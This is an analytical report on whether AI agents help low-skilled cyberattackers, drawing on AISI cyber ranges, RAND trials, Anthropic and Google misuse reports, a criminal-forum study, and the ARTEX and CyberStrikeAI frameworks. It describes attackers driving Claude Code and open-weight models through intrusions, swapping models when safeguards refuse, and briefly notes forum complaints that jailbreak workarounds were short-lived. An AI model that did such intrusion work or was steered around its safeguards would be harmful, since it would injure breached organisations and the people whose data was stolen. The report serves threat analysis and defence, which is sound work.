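Mythos Preview failed on a second practice network, which imitates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of the model also solved this network, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete doubled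 every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far as Opus 4.5. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19. At such prices, a low-skilled attacker could afford many failed runs.

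### Practice systems without defenders

One objection to all these figures is that practice systems are too easy, and AISI partly agrees. Its 32-step network had no staff defending it and lacked security tools that companies often have, and models were not penalized for triggering alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

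Sperisen and colleagues at RAND draw a similar lesson from their retest. They argue that if agents can solve every challenge, the challenges no longer distinguish dangerous models from very dangerous ones, and that future tests need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests are expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Tests of offence alone also leave out the help AI gives to network defenders.

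In December 2026, two OpenAI models defeated Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network yet. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network is a simulated company whose systems AISI had hardened, and that the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) names the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). This answers part of the objection, since the models no longer need a weakness that somebody left for them, but a hardened network is still different from one that people actively watch and defend.

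Tests without defenders can overstate or understate how much AI helps unskilled attackers. Defenders would catch some beginners who use agents, especially because agents generate so much detectable activity, and this would reduce the gain from AI. But many real victims have nobody watching their networks, and an undefended practice system may be a fair model of those networks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda make the more fundamental criticism that tests of a model's ability don't measure whether attackers would adopt the model or how much harm they would do with it. They argue that adoption depends on whether a technique saves attackers money, lets them attack more people, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences.

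Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords and other information. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, even though language models write phishing messages well. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sharp drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Writing the messages was apparently never the main obstacle, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

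The same could be true of intrusions, if the hard part is selling the data or collecting a ransom. But in 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda examined only one use in detail, asking a chatbot for technical help. They rated its risk as moderate, partly because it gave attackers only limited advantages. By their criteria, agents are much more useful to attackers, since they are cheap, need little expertise and can work on many targets. In their framework, a larger pool of attackers also increases harm, and uplift among novices would enlarge that pool.

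### From uplift to the number of attacks

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not reveal how many more attacks succeed. That also depends on how many people try:

*additional successes = number of attackers × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)*

The figures in this example are invented, and each attacker tries once.

| Group | Willing attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Additional successes |
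|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 1,800 |
| Experts | 200 | 60% | 80% | 40 |

In this example, AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for experts and 18 for novices, but the novices add 45 times as many successful attacks because there are 50 times as many of them. Successful attacks by novices rise tenfold, from 200 to 2,000, even though four in five novices still fail with AI. A study that found this failure rate might therefore sound reassuring despite the increase in attacks.

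These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If better defences held the success rate of novices with AI to 10%, the novices would add 800 successes instead of 1,800. If AI led another 5,000 people to try, each with the same 20% chance, they would add 1,000 more successes. Experts might use AI mainly to work faster. If each made five attempts instead of one, they would add 680 successes instead of 40.

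Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. An expert who shuts down a hospital network does far more damage than a beginner who copies a small shop's customer list. In the original example, the two groups would add the same amount of harm if the average expert success did 45 times as much harm as the average novice one, and a gap that large is quite possible.

The example depends most on how many people would attack if they could, which nobody has measured. The accounts that Anthropic banned include only people who used one company's models and got caught. Nobody has measured how often novices succeed against real targets either, with or without AI, because no researcher could ethically run that trial. RAND's estimate for novices on its easiest chain happens to match the 18 points in the example, but it comes from a practice system and from chatbots that are less capable than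 newer agents. The number of attempts each attacker makes and the average harm from a success are also guesses. A randomised trial that gave current agents to real beginners, on a network with people defending it, would replace one of these guesses with a better estimate.

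## Low-skilled attackers in recorded AI-assisted crime

Records of actual crimes are the nearest substitute for a trial on real targets. Many of the most detailed records come from AI companies, which can see what a customer asked for and what the model did in response, but not what the customer could have done without it. A case that looks like a beginner committing a crime they couldn't have managed alone may therefore involve an experienced criminal using AI to save time.

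A few clues help to distinguish novices from skilled attackers. Some attackers have a history of break-ins from before they used AI, and some give the model instructions that only an experienced person would think of. Another clue is what happens when the AI fails, which is partly how Amazon recognised a novice.

### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped during live intrusions and picked out the data worth taking. After the break-ins, it read the victims' financial records to work out what they could pay, then wrote each of them a ransom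 note. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

The attacker was probably not a beginner, although Anthropic presents the case as a sign of falling barriers. The attacker had given the agent a file of standing instructions, with their preferred methods and an order of priority for targets. The file isn't proof of skill, since a beginner could have copied it from somebody else. Still, Anthropic mostly describes the effect as a saving of labour, with one operator having the impact of a whole team in attacks that would have been harder and slower by hand.

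A better example of missing skill in the same report is a criminal who sold AI-written ransomware and seemed unable to build it without AI. According to Anthropic, people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware that would once have required years of training. The makers of exploit kits had to understand what they sold, even though their buyers didn't, but this seller apparently didn't understand the ransomware. The sale is weak evidence of harm because it doesn't show that the ransomware worked on anyone.

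Anthropic's clearest case of dependence on AI involves employment fraud rather than hacking. North Korean workers had obtained remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences to earn money for the regime. Without Claude, they appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or even write to colleagues professionally. Most of their work was ordinary web programming. Models do this well and no defender is trying to stop it, so an intrusion is a harder test of whether AI can make up for a lack of skill.

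### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues explain that the group built a harness connecting the model to openly available penetration-testing tools. Through this harness, the agent mapped networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, and collected passwords and keys, which it used to reach further systems. It chose its next steps itself, including when it encountered unexpected systems. People set the overall direction and controlled the final download of stolen data.

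These attackers were skilled, since they designed the harness, and the AI mainly saved them labour. How much labour it saved is disputed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal of the claim that the attack was 90% autonomous. The rebuttal suggests that such attempts often fail.

The campaign matters for low-skilled attackers because its way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that it has reached every class of attacker the company investigated. The state-sponsored group had to build its own harness, but anyone can now download public attack frameworks that supply much of one.

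### Speed, scale and depth

The September report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It treats uplift as the extra harm an attacker caused with AI, and judges it by speed (how fast an operation moves), scale (how many victims it can handle) and depth. Depth is harder to define, but roughly means how far attackers get into a system and how difficult a task they can take on.

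Unlike trials that measure uplift, recorded crimes have no comparison group, so investigators have to estimate from experience what the attacker would have done without AI. A skilled attacker would also gain speed and scale from a good assistant. Only gains in depth bear directly on the skill barrier, and only if the attacker could not have done the work before.

The table sorts the main cases roughly under these headings.

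| Attackers | Evidence of their own skill | What AI seems to have added |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage operation | Methods and targets match a known state hacking group | Speed: agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Mixed: elaborate tools, but careless about their own security | Speed and scale: one stolen login led to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
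| Chinese-speaking espionage team | At least two were computing students, one with experience at a security company | Depth: more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| Russian-speaking thieves | Earlier break-ins at hotel-booking and financial technology companies | Scale: attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Little known | Scale and depth: access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

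The Russian espionage operators and the thieves who had previously robbed hotel-booking platforms already knew how to break into systems, and AI helped them work faster. The thieves also tried to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen approaches failed.

The two undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking team were training for this kind of work. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. Their agents examined the software of network appliances around the clock, wrote code to exploit suspected flaws and tested it on copies of the products. Finding zero-days had been work for experienced specialists, so AI probably extended what these students could do, but they started well above the level of a low-skilled attacker.

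It is less clear whether the attackers in the ShinyHunters cases were low-skilled. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate's agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic found that operators often set a general goal and left the details to the agent, without necessarily understanding the system they were in. Low-skilled attackers used to get stuck on those details. But someone had to design the collection of passwords on this scale, which takes at least some knowledge of software. The affiliate who searched the apps also left their own servers and passwords exposed, which could mean inexperience or haste.

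The hacktivist comes closest to the feared case of an unskilled person doing an expert's damage. In the spring of 2026, this one person attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supplied them with software. They took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a single campaign-management platform. They then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches and built a dark-web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

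Anthropic writes that AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, a term that normally refers to well-resourced groups that can stay inside a network for a long time. But it offers little evidence of what this person could do beforehand. They built a custom scanner, ran several agents at once and processed a very large amount of data. An ordinary programmer who had never hacked anything might manage that with AI, but a complete beginner would find it much harder. The case is decent evidence that AI can replace hacking experience, but much weaker evidence that it can replace technical knowledge altogether.

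The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", and Anthropic also concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Although the kinds of attack were familiar, the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the students found several new vulnerabilities.

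In nearly all of these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had taken and turned it into money. Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. Giving agents more autonomy lets an attacker do more with fewer resources, but does not by itself make an attack more serious.

### The 832 banned accounts

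The study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 usefully complements individual cases, which are easy to cherry-pick. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the methods in it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 distinct techniques.

Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail for this mapping, so the sample probably leans towards people who were persistent, or at least active. A beginner who asked for help twice, got nowhere and gave up would leave very little to map.

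Most of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. About 560 of them (67%) used it to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. These 54 had the highest risk scores. Anthropic scores risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also saw more people of low and moderate skill using the model for live operations, which is harder to explain by better detection.

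Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled accounts used an average of about 16 techniques each, and the most skilled about 20.

Investigators have traditionally read a long list of techniques as a sign of an experienced attacker or a well-funded team, because each technique took time to learn or required a tool that somebody had to find and operate. An AI agent can already use most of them and picks whichever seems to fit. Investigators who review the logs credit the attacker with everything the agent tried, so the count now partly reflects the model's abilities and how long it ran. The espionage group of November 2025 got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, yet several low-risk accounts used more.

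Skill was also a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared).

Both results depend on how well Claude measured skill for Anthropic from people's prompts and use of tools. An expert who types a lazy one-line request could look like a beginner, and a beginner who pastes in an expert's instructions could look like an expert. Such mistakes blur the groups together, so the true gap in techniques may be wider than 16 against 20, and the true correlation may be stronger than 0.28. Technique counts separate today's Claude users poorly, but the study has no comparable accounts from before AI, so it can't show how well they separated attackers ten years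 ago.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* summarizes the study fairly, but its headline overstates the findings. The study supports the claim that unskilled users now attempt nearly as wide a range of techniques as skilled ones. However, it mostly records what people used the model for, and many of them may never have completed an attack.

### Google's reports

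Google's threat intelligence group draws on investigations of break-ins at companies and its own tracking of attackers, as well as on misuse of Google's Gemini models. It can therefore come across attackers who use other companies' AI.

Google's reports describe a fast change during 2026. In February, Google wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. By May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to industrial-scale use. According to CyberInsider, the September edition included a financially motivated attacker who used several agents to build and launch a mass password theft in under six hours. In a November report subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", Google wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks that run several agents, such as ARTEX.

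Six hours is impressively fast, but the attacker seems to have been skilled. They had already taken over part of an organisation's cloud systems and had given the agents instructions prepared in advance, much like the extortionist of 2025.

The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes Google's John Hultquist, who added that attackers' operations had benefited. If he is right, investigators can no longer learn much about an attacker from signs of AI in an attack, because attackers use it whether or not they need it.

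### What criminals tell each other

The most careful sceptical evidence comes from the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, where Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied what people on cybercrime forums say about AI. They searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts, for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it). Their main sample has 97,895 discussions begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher then read more than 20,000 others. A later sample runs to 10 July 2026, and they read 575 discussions from it closely.

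The study covers whatever models forum members were using at the time, rather than testing a particular one. They most often used ChatGPT, but also Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and some chatbots sold specifically to criminals. For most of the period, members asked a chatbot for code and ran it by hand.

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that newcomers had successfully used AI tools to learn hacking or build working software. People who could already program found AI useful, mainly for routine coding that they would otherwise have done with web searches and cheat sheets. Many were talking about their day jobs or hobbies. Forum members explained that you need to understand code to see what has broken and to ask the model for the right fix. When one user showed off a method for disguising malware with AI, a more experienced member replied that malware like that would be very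 easy to stop.

The study suggests several reasons for this besides the models' limited capability. Low-skilled criminals already had ready-made scripts, which were often free and more dependable than code from a chatbot. Newcomers also came to the forums for company and status, which they did not want from a machine. Safeguards were also an obstacle, and from late 2024 members complained that workarounds rarely lasted more than a week, while open-weight models were slower and gave poorer results.

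Chatbots made for criminals were mostly disappointing. People claiming to be the developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". In early 2026, Google found that a service advertised as having its own model relied on commercial ones.

AI made more difference in parts of the underground economy that don't involve breaking into computers, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. These businesses earn very little from each page or message, so they benefit directly when text costs less to produce. They had also relied on automation for years.

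From January 2026, vibe coding with Claude spread widely on the forums, as it did in ordinary software companies. Newcomers complained that they still couldn't get anything useful without expertise, and many people who finished a program found that nobody would pay for it. Agents mostly took over dull administrative work. Sellers of fake access to Claude cheated some would-be customers, a fraud that Anthropic also describes.

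Hughes and colleagues compare these findings with two possible futures. In "vibercrime", coding assistants help more people enter cybercrime, but the business stays much as it was. In the "stand-alone complex", AI packages the capabilities of a whole criminal gang into a product that one person can run. The researchers see traces of both and advise policymakers not to panic.

Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) appeared in May, before the researchers had collected their later sample. It also says they analysed over 100 million posts, but that is the size of the database they searched. Even the later sample ends in July 2026, the month ARTEX was released. The study is good evidence about beginners using chatbots and early coding agents, but it can't show what beginners did with the attack frameworks that followed.

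Forum data is also incomplete. It leaves out invitation-only groups, many criminals may have moved to services such as Discord and Telegram, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were really helping, forum members would by now be selling tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for tools that are hard to use, but less convincing for a free framework that accepts instructions in plain English, because its users have less need of a seller or a teacher.

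### How far to trust the evidence

The banned accounts and the forums largely concern different people, which could explain why they seem to support opposite conclusions. Four in five of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, and all of them had done enough to attract attention. The forums include anyone who tried a chatbot once and complained about it. Both sources are consistent with a minority of beginners gaining a lot from agents while most gain almost nothing from chatbots. RAND's trial, which found small and uncertain gains from chatbots, fits the forum evidence quite well.

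Each AI company also sees only its own users, so a beginner whom Anthropic bans can switch to an open-weight model, as many ARTEX users did, and disappear from the record. Stolen accounts can also hide attackers. The French-speaking hacktivist used only other people's access to Claude for a month, so the activity at first appeared to come from legitimate customers.

Failures are even harder to count. An AI company sees the request but may not learn whether the attack worked. Investigators called in by a victim see the damage but often not the prompts, and nobody calls them about a failed attack. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. If 1,000 beginners tried an agent and a company published the five most striking successes, readers would see the same five stories whether 10 or 500 of the beginners had succeeded. The hacktivist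 who broke into 14 of 42 targets is a rare case where the number of attempts is known, and it describes only one person.

The old incentives to exaggerate cybercrime apply to AI too, and Hughes and colleagues add that AI companies and security vendors generally don't share the underlying data. On 16 November 2026, the day it released its latest threat report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which describes the move to autonomous attacks and presents a Google product for stopping them. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because a report on Claude's part in crime makes the product look powerful and the company vigilant, but also shows that its safeguards failed.

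Academics can have commitments too. Years before the forum study, Collier argued that technical skill matters less in cybercrime than people think, and a researcher with that view may be quicker to read a quiet forum as a sign that little has changed. But the forum researchers describe their sampling in detail and let other academics apply for the data, so people who disagree can check the findings, which outsiders can't do with the 832 accounts.

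Criminal trials may eventually provide better evidence about attackers' skill. Police who seize an attacker's computers can examine earlier failed attempts, what the person had studied and what they could do before they had an AI agent, none of which appears in a chat log.

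## ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI: publication, misuse and withdrawal

The forum study stopped just as ARTEX appeared, but security companies and government agencies have since investigated many break-ins by people who used it. Their reports make ARTEX the best-documented case of a published attack framework, from its release to its developer's attempt to withdraw it.

### From release to removal

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* dates it to late July. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August, so the accounts may differ by only a few days.

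Greig describes Autumn-27 as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Autumn-27 had earlier written ScopeSentry, a program popular in China that lists an organisation's internet-facing systems and checks them for vulnerabilities. ARTEX added AI agents to that work. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing within a defined scope, and nothing in the public reports suggests the developer was insincere.

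Attackers found it within weeks. The FBI has recorded misuse since at least August. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found that one attacker had left working files open to the public in mid-August. TechRadar reports that the file names pointed to payment and gaming services as further targets. The attacker's activities became public about seven weeks later, on 7 October, when CrowdStrike described them in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

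By then ARTEX had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars on GitHub. A star is a bookmark, so the count roughly indicates interest but doesn't measure how many people ran the program.

Autumn-27 responded the next day, 8 October. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes the developer's statement that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer denied any connection with the attacks and said that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no further updates. The FBI says the code was removed that same day, while Greig writes only that the developer "eventually" took it down.

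Removing the original ARTEX did not remove its copies. Anyone on GitHub can fork a project, which creates an independent copy under their own account that remains if the original disappears. The FBI found that ARTEX survived in forks, archived copies, localised versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Some of these may be easier for beginners to use than the original, because its developer wrote in Chinese and others have since translated it. Others have different names, according to TechRadar, so a search for "ARTEX" would miss them.

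The FBI published its alert on 13 November, five weeks after the removal. An update on 5 December described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards automated attacks, and listed government and law enforcement among the targets. The FBI advised organisations to let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines at once, and to have people review the decisions afterwards. It also recommended that they run automated tests on their own networks, which Autumn-27 had said was the purpose of ARTEX, because an occasional penetration test measures resistance only to attackers who work at human speed.

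### The recorded harm

The clearest harm to individuals was in South Korea, where attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to late September and early October. At one bank the attacker got in through a loan inquiry service for brokers, and at another through a mobile system for employees. Neither is among a bank's best-protected systems. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems like these, as well as supplier portals and old services left running.

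A larger case involved ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup service relied on an application with extensive rights in customers' Microsoft 365 systems, so an attacker who controlled that application could gain access to many customers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940.

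*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that, just before the ConnectWise attack, the group spent four days trying to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 unsuccessful attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and the campaign failed. On 15 October it turned to ConnectWise. After signing in, the agents also explored the network, changed privileged roles and set up lasting access in some customers' systems. ConnectWise shut services down two days later and began to restore them on 21 October.

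Speed and persistence alone therefore achieved little. The group succeeded when it found a supplier that its targets already trusted.

The number of customers compromised is uncertain. The FBI says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (customer organisations with their own separate area in Microsoft's cloud). Kapko quotes Microsoft as saying that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" that many. Microsoft did not say how many were compromised, and added that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone looked at or stole data. In the headline of *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Tom's Hardware describes the 2,250 as organisations where the agents tried to sign in.

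The figure is best read as the number of customers the attackers could reach. They probably broke into far fewer, though not a negligible number. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft's assessment that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed but the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

In several of those cases, the group went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI gives the same figure in its alert, just before warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so its speed is poor evidence of what a beginner could do, though a reader of the alert could easily conclude that beginners are breaking into companies in three hours.

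Other cases have been reported in less detail. Greig writes that victims include Japanese financial institutions, and that Amazon found one campaign had used faked live video to pass cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. The developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack reported attacks involving ARTEX in November. Sabin writes that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Like the figure of 2,250 tenants, this counts all targets, whether or not the attacks succeeded.

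### Counting the exposed consoles

ARTEX users control the agents from a console, a web page hosted on their own server. Many have left this page open to the whole internet, so outsiders can count the exposed consoles. Lake's Censys article *ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November, reported 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles. The FBI's alert eight days later reported over 1,600.

Greig traces the FBI's figure to Censys as well, so the two numbers are not independent estimates. The higher one may come from a later scan. Both are probably too high as counts of separate users. According to TechRadar, about 650 of the 1,465 hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves about 815 distinct installations. If the FBI's figure includes the same share of duplicates, its 1,600 hosts would amount to about 890 installations.

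The installations also don't necessarily belong to attackers. TechRadar's article opens by calling all of the roughly 1,500 instances malicious, but later reports Censys's warning that some are not. *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same research, cites Censys's Silas Cutler as saying that authorised testers run many of them. On 155 of the hosts, or about a tenth, Censys found at least one other tool that attackers commonly use. Professional testers use several of these tools too, so finding one doesn't prove a crime.

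The scan also misses some users. ARTEX works on a machine that the internet can't reach, and a careful operator would run it that way. The count therefore overrepresents careless users, and the true total must be higher by an unknown amount.

According to Сизов, the roughly 800 distinct installations were open without a password. A stranger who found one could potentially launch attacks from it without installing anything. This barrier is lower than the developer intended, and the attack would at first seem to come from the server's owner.

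### CyberStrikeAI and Cairn

CyberStrikeAI is a similar framework with a larger following, and a company owned it for its last two months. Its GitHub page carried an instruction to run it only on systems that users owned or had explicit permission to test. It was meant to combine planning, human oversight and evidence in an auditable workspace. Professional testers would value these features because their clients want to know exactly what happened on their networks, but the features do not hinder criminals.

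ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, bought the project in late September 2026. A copy of the GitHub page archived on 10 October shows more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company was discontinuing the tool immediately because attackers had abused it. ThreatBook removed the code from GitHub and warned users to question the safety of any forks. At least one fork was still available when the article appeared.

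The warning is sensible because whoever controls a fork can change the code. Anyone who downloads an attack framework from a stranger and runs it is exposing their own machine to that code, and beginners are the least likely to notice if it does more than it claims to.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described one of the campaigns earlier in November. The attackers targeted educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After the initial break-in, they used CyberStrikeAI to explore the network and eventually take full control of it.

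CyberStrikeAI had about four times as many stars as ARTEX, yet ARTEX appears far more often in the official warnings. Stars are evidently a poor guide to misuse, and a platform that monitored only its most popular projects could miss more heavily misused ones.

Attackers have also used Cairn, another free framework. According to Sabin, the security company Palo Alto Networks found that Chinese-speaking hackers had used it in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Google found Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. These operations overlapped with the first weeks of ARTEX, so attackers had a choice of frameworks from the start. Some evidently used more than one, as at least 70 of the hosts in the Censys scan ran both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI.

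### Why people kept sharing ARTEX

Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November, more than six weeks after its developer had withdrawn it. Cox asked them why and raised the requests to take the tool down. The title of the resulting article, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, is one justification for keeping it online, and an accompanying newsletter is titled with a refusal, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026).

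The justification is largely true of any single copy. If fifty people offer the same program and one stops, anyone who wants it can get it from the other forty-nine. But each of the fifty can make this argument, and the code is widely available partly because they all do. The argument also leaves out differences in how well attackers can find software. A state-backed group keeps its own copy, so removing every public one wouldn't affect it. A low-skilled attacker depends on a version that turns up in an ordinary search, comes with instructions and still works. If removing prominent copies has any effect, it will mostly be on low-skilled attackers.

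Programs that depend on outside AI services also need upkeep, because they stop working properly when those services change, and Autumn-27 has promised no more updates. Storing the old code adds little to what attackers already have, but translating it, repairing it or connecting it to newer models adds quite a lot. The point that the code is "already copied" therefore applies much better to storing it than to changing it.

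A better defence of redistribution is that defenders need copies too. Tracebit could not have run ARTEX 59 times against its decoys without a copy, and companies that want to recognise an attack have to know what the tool does. Still, security companies can share the code privately with each other, so most of this benefit doesn't require a public download page.

### Notices, late withdrawal and the choice of model

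Neither Autumn-27's stated purpose nor CyberStrikeAI's warning kept attackers away. This is unsurprising, because someone who has decided to rob a bank's customers has already accepted a much bigger risk than that of breaking a software project's conditions. Such notices require users to have permission from the system's owner, but there is usually only the user's word that they have it.

Notices may still do some good. They show honest beginners where the limits are and help developers deny responsibility, as Autumn-27 did. Some curious people may have read the warning and stopped, without leaving any record. But the evidence gives no reason to think that notices protect against criminals.

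Withdrawal came too late to prevent the worst recorded attacks. Storm-0940 targeted ConnectWise a week after Autumn-27's statement, with a tool it had been using since September, so nothing the developer did in October could have taken the tool away from it. To prevent the known misuse, Autumn-27 would have had to act by mid-August, two or three weeks after publication and well before any public report of abuse. A developer who waits for proof of harm before withdrawing a framework will almost always be too late to stop the attackers who found it first.

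ThreatBook was in a still weaker position, because CyberStrikeAI was already public when the company bought it. Even if ThreatBook had deleted the tool that same day, forks would have remained.

Withdrawal may still be useful. It ended the developer's free updates, and it may have put off people who heard about ARTEX only from the news and gave up when the original page was gone, though nobody has measured that. The closest evidence is a statement in late November from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, reported by The Hacker News, that the number of AI agents accessible via the internet had "almost doubled" since October. Even if withdrawal slowed the spread of ARTEX, the wider field kept growing.

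Controlling the model is more promising in principle, but ARTEX users can connect any model they like. Attackers preferred cheap Chinese models, mostly from DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI said showed no noticeable safeguards against this kind of work. The attacker in South Korea mainly used a DeepSeek model but also had Claude Code and Grok running. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying operation that paired DeepSeek with another commercial model.

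If one model refuses, the user can switch to another. Сизов notes that ARTEX is popular with people who can't get the most advanced cybersecurity models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of them are presumably honest testers. Restrictions on those models may also matter less as others catch up. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, told Sabin that open-weight models were getting close to the leading ones and, combined with tools like ARTEX and Cairn, were "really hitting organizations hard".

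### How much of the harm was due to ARTEX

Some of the attackers who used ARTEX would have used something else if it had not been published, so not every attack carried out with it can be attributed to its publication. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, before the first recorded misuse of ARTEX. In about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treats ARTEX as one of several such frameworks.

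The state-sponsored group of November 2025 had built its own harness, so a free one would have saved it some work at most. But criminals without programmers mainly had other free frameworks as alternatives to ARTEX, so the harm from publishing any one framework depends on how many others are already available. The first one published may do far more damage than the tenth, although all ten developers could say that theirs made no difference.

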